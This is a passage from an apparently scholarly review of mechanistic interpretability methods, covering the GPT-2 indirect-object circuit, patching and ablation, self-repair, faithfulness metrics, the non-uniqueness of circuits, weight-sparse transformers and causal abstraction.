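
- An **attention head** moves information between tokens. It forms a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each token up to that point. The better the match, the more the head attends to that token, and it adds a transformed copy of what it finds there (the value) to the current token's stream.
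- An **MLP block** transforms the information at each token separately.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

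### Twenty-six heads

A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any repeated name, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the 144 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this algorithm.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | From "went" back to the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
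| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
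| Negative name mover | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Replace the name movers if someone ablates them |

The negative name movers make GPT-2 less likely to give the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when it is wrong.

### Finding the heads that matter

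The main tool was activation patching. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher runs both prompts, saving the activations from the first, then reruns the second with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

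Wang and colleagues patched in the other direction, to disrupt the right answer. They ran the sentence about Mary and John but replaced a head's activation with the one it produces when the same sentence contains three unrelated names. No name is repeated in that version, so the replacement carries no useful information.

A head can affect the output directly, by adding to the final residual stream, or indirectly, through later heads that use its output. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes what a head sends along one chosen route and holds the other heads at their original activations. Patching the direct route to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference for three heads, the name movers, and a large rise for two others, the negative name movers. The researchers then worked backwards through the circuit, first finding the S-inhibition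 heads, which affect the name movers' queries.

All this is evidence of causal relevance, like the evidence from silencing a brain area. By itself it would not show that a name mover copies names.

### Finding out what they do

Three measurements provided evidence of the name movers' role. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also passed names directly through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

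The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that changed one or both of these signals, then patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the model's run on the original sentence. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Correct position | Reversed position |
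|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99N

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. N is 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The model then favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

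This is much better evidence of a causal role than the damage caused by removing the heads, because the replacement values have a known meaning and the output changes accordingly. However, Wang and colleagues fitted the formula after seeing the results, so it describes the heads' effects rather than predicting them. They also couldn't say exactly what the position signal is, though it seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference.

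The evidence is thinner for the earlier heads. For example, Wang and colleagues didn't have time to check how the duplicate token heads detect a repeat. They also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit. Ablating any single block after the first leaves the model able to do the task, but ablating all of these later blocks together makes it fail. The MLPs are therefore doing something necessary that their account doesn't describe.

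The proposed algorithm did lead to one prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%. This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, but provides little evidence about which heads do so. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

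### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole, against three criteria that researchers still use:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. It kept 87% of the logit difference.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should still perform alike after losing the same heads. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference.
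- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

The completeness test checks for redundancy. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit with only one copy is still faithful. Removing that copy from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model still works and the circuit does not.

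A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of them showed that it was less complete, but the deliberate search found equally large gaps between circuit and model for both. So neither the faithfulness score nor the hardest completeness test gave a reason to prefer the more detailed explanation.

### When other heads take over

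Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. After the knockout, other heads, including some that had contributed little before, had large direct effects on the output.

Researchers call this self-repair. Brains can also compensate for a loss, but the model does so within a single run, without any change to its connections. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair between whole attention layers during factual recall, where knocking out one layer increased the effect of another.

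*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a worked example in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. Measuring the head's importance by the damage from ablation would therefore capture less than half of what it directly contributes in the intact model.

The name "backup" suggests heads that wait for a failure and then switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these heads are at work all along. They varied the signal from two name movers gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer:

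contribution = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the name movers' signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither name, and −1 when it is fully reversed. "Own" is the part of the head's contribution that doesn't depend on the name movers, and γ is how strongly the head responds to them. If γ is negative, the head's response opposes their signal, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens.

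The intervention could reach ten later heads in the circuit, and seven of them followed this rule, all with a negative γ. The strongest by far was one of the negative name movers, at −0.89. Reducing λ from 1 to 0 therefore raises its contribution by 0.89, compared with 0.13 for the most responsive backup head. Much of the apparent repair would then come from a head that suppresses the answer less when there is less to suppress. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar when they removed the name movers and the same head's effect on the answer turned from negative to positive.

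Ahmad and colleagues tested only ten heads on this task, and their data show that the response is smooth but don't prove that it is linear. If they are right, ablation still understates what the name movers do, but the heads that compensate respond to the name movers by the same rule as before the ablation.

### What to put in place of a head

The three usual replacement values remove different things:

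- **Zero ablation** can disrupt later components that rely on the component's usual average.
- **Mean ablation** removes what varies between the inputs in the average and keeps what they share.
- **Resample ablation** uses the value from one other input, as in activation patching.

Wang and colleagues replaced ablated activity with its average over sentences containing three different names. The next word in those sentences should also be a name, so the averages preserve any activity indicating that a name comes next. Zero ablation would remove that activity, and the circuit itself would have to compute that a name comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

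They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection looks necessary. In the same program, resample ablation leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every input, so the connection looks irrelevant.

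Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit and found that its faithfulness ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating the connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating their whole outputs. In the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit outperformed the full model.

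The circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gave their circuit substantially higher scores, which varied enormously between sentences. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

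Newer studies have found similar problems. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), most automatically discovered circuits for the same task in GPT-2 scored poorly even on the kind of sentence used to find them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria to more recent models. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and one of 189 heads outperformed the full model.

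### Right answers without the mistakes

GPT-2 small gets this task wrong a little less than 1% of the time. If the circuit is the mechanism behind the model's choices, it should usually make the same mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using three kinds of replacement value. The third, optimal ablation, uses constants trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average logit difference.

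| Ablation outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Model's right answers reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

A trivial program that always chose the indirect object would reproduce all of GPT-2's right answers and none of its errors. Under mean ablation, the circuit's answers are close to that program's. With resampling, the circuit reproduces more of GPT-2's errors, but this gain is partly offset by new mistakes on sentences that GPT-2 gets right.

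Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the circuit that would make it reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or shifting the output towards the wrong name worked less well. In some cases they could trace how a restored head led to a particular mistake, for example by changing the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

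The original circuit therefore explains reasonably well how the model usually succeeds, but it omits heads that help determine what the model does on harder sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still presents the 26 heads as the full, causally described circuit. That claim was already too strong in 2022, when Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit had failed the completeness test.

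### Necessary for which sentence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim more than patching can show. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. From lowest to highest, the questions are whether two things go together, what happens on average if we change something, and whether a particular outcome would have been different had we changed it.

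Patching a set of components S belongs on the middle rung. It shows that changing S is enough to shift the model's outputs, on average over the prompts tested:

average output with S changed ≠ average output normally

In Joshi and colleagues' terms, S is a sufficient handle on the behaviour. (This is weaker than the sufficiency of a circuit that works on its own.) They put necessity on the top rung, as a claim about a particular input x₀:

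output on x₀ with S ablated ≠ output on x₀ normally

The average logit difference after an ablation doesn't show how many of the model's answers changed. Suppose the difference is normally 4 on each of four sentences. One ablation lowers it to 1 on all four, and the model still gets every answer right. Another ablation also gives an average of 1, but it leaves the difference at 4 on three sentences and lowers it to −8 on the fourth, which the model now gets wrong.

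Many researchers use "necessary" to describe an average effect, as neuroscientists usually do. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) call a circuit for syllogisms necessary if ablating its heads lowers the model's performance, measured by the average logit difference. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) use a stricter definition, which requires that ablating the circuit remove the behaviour. A circuit with a working duplicate isn't necessary by this definition, just as neither of two redundant genes is necessary.

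Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this to the field's vocabulary still being new, not to the findings being unreliable.

Their demand for evidence about particular inputs seems easier to meet in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the heads ablated and compare the answers. As they say, it is harder to specify what to hold fixed. If the later heads are frozen at their normal activations, removing the name movers' direct contribution greatly reduces the logit difference. If the later heads can respond, the average logit difference falls by only 5%, and the model presumably still answers "Mary" in most sentences. So whether the name movers are necessary for a given answer depends on whether the later heads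 are frozen.

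## Whether ablation-identified circuits are specific and unique

Nearly half of the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor were necessary for all three games tested, but someone who had tested only Space Invaders could have mistaken them for a circuit specific to that game. Researchers who study a language model one task at a time could make the same mistake. If they stop at the first circuit that passes their tests, they also won't know whether another would pass.

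### Comparing the circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five models with about two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

They estimated each component's effect on the answer by multiplying the difference between its activations on the original prompt and on an altered prompt by how sensitive the answer is to that activation. They did this for 1,000 examples of each task. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

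Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the sensitivity differently. They also defined components at two scales, either as whole attention heads and MLP blocks or as individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

Ablating any large part of a model does some damage. To allow for this, they compared each circuit with a random control, which was a set of other components of the same size and with the same mix of types:

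necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

To measure specificity, they compared the circuit with the circuits for other tasks:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating each other task's circuit

Suppose a model gets 80% of additions right. Ablating the control lowers its accuracy to 60%, and ablating the addition circuit lowers it to 20%, so the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. Ablating the circuits for the other five tasks lowers accuracy on addition by 60, 55, 60, 55 and 65 points, an average of 59. Ablating the addition circuit lowers it by 60 points, so the specificity gap is only 1 point, and addition depends on the other tasks' circuits about as much as on its own.

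The real results for heads and MLP blocks looked much like this. In the table, reuse is the share of one example's top components that also belong to the task's circuit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

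Most of the circuits were necessary by the formula above, but a circuit could be highly reused across examples without being necessary. For Boolean logic, the circuits for different examples contained mostly the same components, but ablating those components hurt performance only slightly more than ablating the control.

MLP blocks explain much of the lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, only 26 of which are MLP blocks, and a circuit made of a tenth of the components has about 23. MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models, so the circuit for almost any task includes most of the model's MLP blocks. In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

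Ablation can't show why two tasks share a circuit. In 2024 Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the two tasks might instead share parts that every task needs. Ablation also can't tell us whether such parts are permissive, like the steady input that Nif provides for birdsong, or perform a computation common to all tasks, such as looking up what a word means.

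Addition was the only task with a set of components that mattered much more to it than to the other tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in the addition circuit and not in the circuit they were comparing it with, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Ablating a task's neuron circuit, by contrast, usually hurt that task far more than the others, but the circuit included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tested features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model's activations. In the one model they tested, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

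The choice of method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Circuits that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a second circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They defined a circuit as a set of connections between components, and set all other connections to zero. They used an optimiser to search for a small set with which the model still produced the right name, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

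The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time. They had 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of those in either. (Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.)

Removing either circuit left the model doing no better than guessing, so each also looked necessary. This is surprising because more than 90% of the other circuit remains, and that circuit can do the task alone. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model now pushes the output toward wrong answers. Under either explanation, a circuit can pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency without being the only one that does.

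Chen and colleagues then found twenty circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together, the circuits used 7,382 connections, only 11 of which were in all twenty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task. But those 11 connections alone were enough to get more than 90% of the answers right, so the circuits had more in common than the small overlap suggests.

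Three of the 11 form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, and this path alone was right 86.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are not essential:

| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | At least 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | About 31% |
| All three | 31.2% |

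The model can do without any one of the three, but removing any two severely harms its performance, so it would be misleading to call the group dispensable. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only when they split the task by which name comes first in the sentence and looked for a separate circuit for each half.

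The three-connection path may also get the right answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Its attention head appears to be one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name in the intact model. With almost all of its inputs removed, the head may spread its attention evenly and suppress whichever name occurs more often. "Mary" would then score higher because "John" occurs twice. Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, but a circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that it works the same way when the rest of the model is running.

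The circuits also varied less under a stricter test of faithfulness. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits for this task shared 6.4% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when each circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues think the stricter test retains connections that have little to do with the task. It could equally be that only some of the many circuits that get the answer right can also match the model's probabilities.

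Chen and colleagues give a general argument for expecting more than one circuit. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the right answer's lead, different sets of connections can add up to the same total. For example, if four connections contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1, the 3 and the 1 give a lead of 4, and so do the two 2s, though the pairs share no connection. A large model has an enormous number of possible sets, and a circuit only needs a big enough lead to choose the right word. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap must exist if contributions add up in roughly this way.

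### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, worked with groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions needed two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar.

Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step only, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Two small models then ranked the intermediate answer (here, Simba) above the final one for 10 of 11 questions, and a third did so for 8 of 10. Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the ranking.

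The whole group was rarely needed to change the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. Yavuz also found pairs of subsets that had no neurons in common but could each change the answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, such pairs turned up for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 in the three models.

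These pairs occurred for 13 of the 15 questions where the model initially gave the right answer only a small lead, and for 4 of the 13 where the lead was large. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. A small lead is easy to overturn in several ways, so having several sufficient subsets partly reflects how small the lead was, and may be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

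The 12 neurons were at least fairly specific. Their effects carried over to other wordings of the same question but were much weaker on different questions.

On an easier task, a group of neurons passed the standard tests without carrying relevant information. A model had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, nothing changed, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model relied on, which makes them permissive for this task.

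A random control like the one in Li and Subramani's formula would not have revealed this, so Yavuz recommends a second control that takes its replacement values from other questions.

### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same operations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They built five versions of the task, one for each of four levels of word frequency and one mixed, and extracted three circuits for each version in each of five models, for a total of 75 circuits.

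The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same word frequency shared 38.5% of their connections on average, while two for different frequencies shared 36.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Only 15.4% of the connections appeared in all five versions of the task, which could easily suggest that the model has partly separate circuits for rare words.

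Makou and colleagues then took the connections common to all five versions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped almost as much with the other versions as with the one they came from. In the largest model, the average improvement on the other versions was 97% as large. If the connections found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, adding them should have helped mainly with those.

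Only 1–2% of these version-specific connections reappeared when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words of the same frequency. The search seems to have selected more or less arbitrarily between connections that could replace one another. By contrast, connections found in most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words, and found the activations interchangeable.

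A negative finding like this is convincing only if the method could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "use the answer you memorised". In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same method correctly identified different circuits with different functions.

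This only partly answers Chen and colleagues, whose circuits overlapped far less and came from a search that penalised overlap. But it shows that different connections aren't evidence of different mechanisms until someone has tested each circuit on the other's inputs.

Makou and colleagues also warn that lenient scoring can hide how much the choice of connections matters. Many researchers leave all of a component's outgoing connections working if it has one connection in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

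### What a proof of minimality adds

One might hope that the smallest possible circuit would be the right one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four things that "minimal" can mean, and illustrate them with a toy network of six components. Its inputs are x1 and x2, and its output is the exclusive-or of all six components:

- v1 copies x2.
- v2 and v3 each copy x1.
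- v4 and v5 each compute the exclusive-or of x1 and x2.
- v6 is always 0.

The two copies of x1 cancel out, as do v4 and v5, so the network's output is always x2. A circuit works if it also gives x2 for every input when the missing components are set to 0.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
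| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one component or combination breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if it loses any one component, but it works if it loses v2 and v3 together. A search that removes one component at a time could stop at all three and miss the simpler circuit of v1 alone.

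Subset-minimality rules this out but still doesn't identify a unique circuit. Both v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4 are subset-minimal, and they use different algorithms. The component v1 copies x2, while the pair computes x2 from x1 and whether the two inputs differ. Choosing the smallest circuit would select v1, but the intact network contains both circuits, and their sizes aren't evidence of which matters more.

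Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input within a small range, not just the ones tested. In four small image-recognition networks, circuits found by ordinary testing met this standard 9.5–46.5% of the time. The proven circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. On one set of photographs, the proofs took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for ordinary testing, and current tools cannot handle the largest models.

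Such a proof would resolve the objection that a circuit matches the model only on average. It wouldn't show what each component does, or that no other circuit would pass.

### The dispute over "language network" units

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text and set them to zero, which made the models worse at language tasks. The researchers concluded that these units form a language network.

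Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, think this inference is flawed. Some neurons in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to select these neurons. Even rounding their values too coarsely can ruin a model's performance, so the damage might come from disturbing a few extreme neurons that every task depends on.

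A random control doesn't address this objection, because a random set would contain few of the extreme neurons. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with the least active units, but those aren't extreme either. A better experiment would use control units with equally large values that don't distinguish sentences from non-words, and would also include tasks that don't depend on language.

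Similar problems affect work on whole languages. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), setting the top 1% of "core language" parameters to zero made models several orders of magnitude worse at predicting text. The researchers took this as confirmation that the parameters are critical for language, but a model that damaged would probably do badly at any task.

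Ablating the units for one language and testing the model on another is more informative. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) did this for Chinese and English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating the English units hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The results also changed with the method used to identify important units.

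Hanna and colleagues searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the other five used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. If models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the five formal tasks should have overlapped heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, barely more than the 0.11 between a formal and a non-formal task.

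Yet the circuit for one formal task performed better on other formal tasks than on non-formal ones. As with rare and common words in the copying task, the overlap between circuits did not match how well they performed each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues think the formal tasks may share mechanisms even though there is no single region for them.

### Stroke lesions as an outside standard

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more hopeful about borrowing from neuroscience. They argue that interpretability researchers have nothing outside the model to check their findings against. Neurologists, however, have spent more than a century relating damage in particular parts of the brain to particular language problems.

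They started with stroke patients who had named pictures (214 people) or completed sentences (184). They trained a statistical model to use the proportions of different kinds of error, such as saying a related word or getting the sounds wrong, to predict which of 24 brain regions were damaged. They then disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that handles both pictures and text, gave it the same tests, and used its errors to predict a "lesion". They compared this prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar.

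The match was better than for five random patients in 67% of picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence-completion conditions. Errors in meaning corresponded to damage along one brain pathway and errors in sound to damage along another, as in people.

This is weaker evidence about the language model's internals than it may seem, because the procedure uses only the model's mix of errors. A simple program that produced the same mix at random would match the same patients equally well. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

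Still, their tests distinguish types of error, which is more useful than a single accuracy score. If disrupting one layer reliably caused errors of meaning and disrupting another caused errors of sound, that would be a clue to what each layer does, just as the pattern of errors helped distinguish the exclusive-or circuits.

### Circuits small enough to read

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In most language models, each component takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

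They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text. They were also necessary, because ablating them alone severely damaged performance.

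The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. This account gives every part a causal role, and Gao and colleagues checked it by patching activations.

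A circuit for closing Python lists led to a falsifiable prediction. A nested list has to end with two brackets instead of one. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model can tell them apart. After 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly write a single closing bracket.

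Gao and colleagues found that the whole model did fail in this way on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may also rely on an average. Ablation alone could have shown that the attention head was necessary for closing lists, but to predict when it would go wrong, the researchers needed to know what it computes.

Sparse models may also have fewer alternative circuits because they have fewer connections. A search that penalises overlap, like Chen and colleagues', would be a good test of this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

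Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple to explain in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun training sparse models to imitate the internal activations of ordinary ones, which could help explain models that people use, but these results are preliminary.

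## Stating the algorithm first: causal abstraction and its limits

Gao and colleagues could predict when their model would close a list wrongly because they had worked out what its circuit computes. Causal abstraction is a way to test such an account. Researchers first write down an algorithm that might explain a behaviour and propose which of the network's activations represent each variable in it. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly describes what would happen if one of the algorithm's variables changed.

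The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, set out for two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with that variable forced to the noted value. The output is the prediction.
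3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly carry the variable.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activations in place of its own, and compare the output with the prediction.

The last two steps are ordinary activation patching. The difference is that the algorithm fixes the expected result before anyone touches the network.

### Swapping values in the exclusive-or circuits

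The exclusive-or circuits show what causal abstraction adds to silencing. Suppose our algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first is true. We hypothesize that a circuit's second hidden unit encodes whether both inputs are on.

We take 10 as the base and 11 as the source. The algorithm computes that at least one input is on in the base, takes the value of "both inputs on" from the source, and outputs 0. We then run each circuit on 10, but set its second unit to the value that unit has on 11. The table also shows the same swap with 00 as the source, and how many of the 16 possible pairs of base and source give the output the algorithm predicts.

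| Circuit | Second unit | Output on 10 with value from 11 | Output on 10 with value from 00 | Matches out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Both inputs on | 0 | 1 | |
| A | AND | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| B | x2 and not x1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| C | NAND | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| D | EQUAL | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first swap rules out B and groups A with C. Setting the units to zero did not group A with C, because their codes are reversed. The swap avoids that problem because the replacement value comes from the circuit itself. On input 11, the AND unit in A is on and the NAND unit in C is off, and both values stand for "both inputs on". In Marr's terms, A and C share an algorithm but implement it differently.

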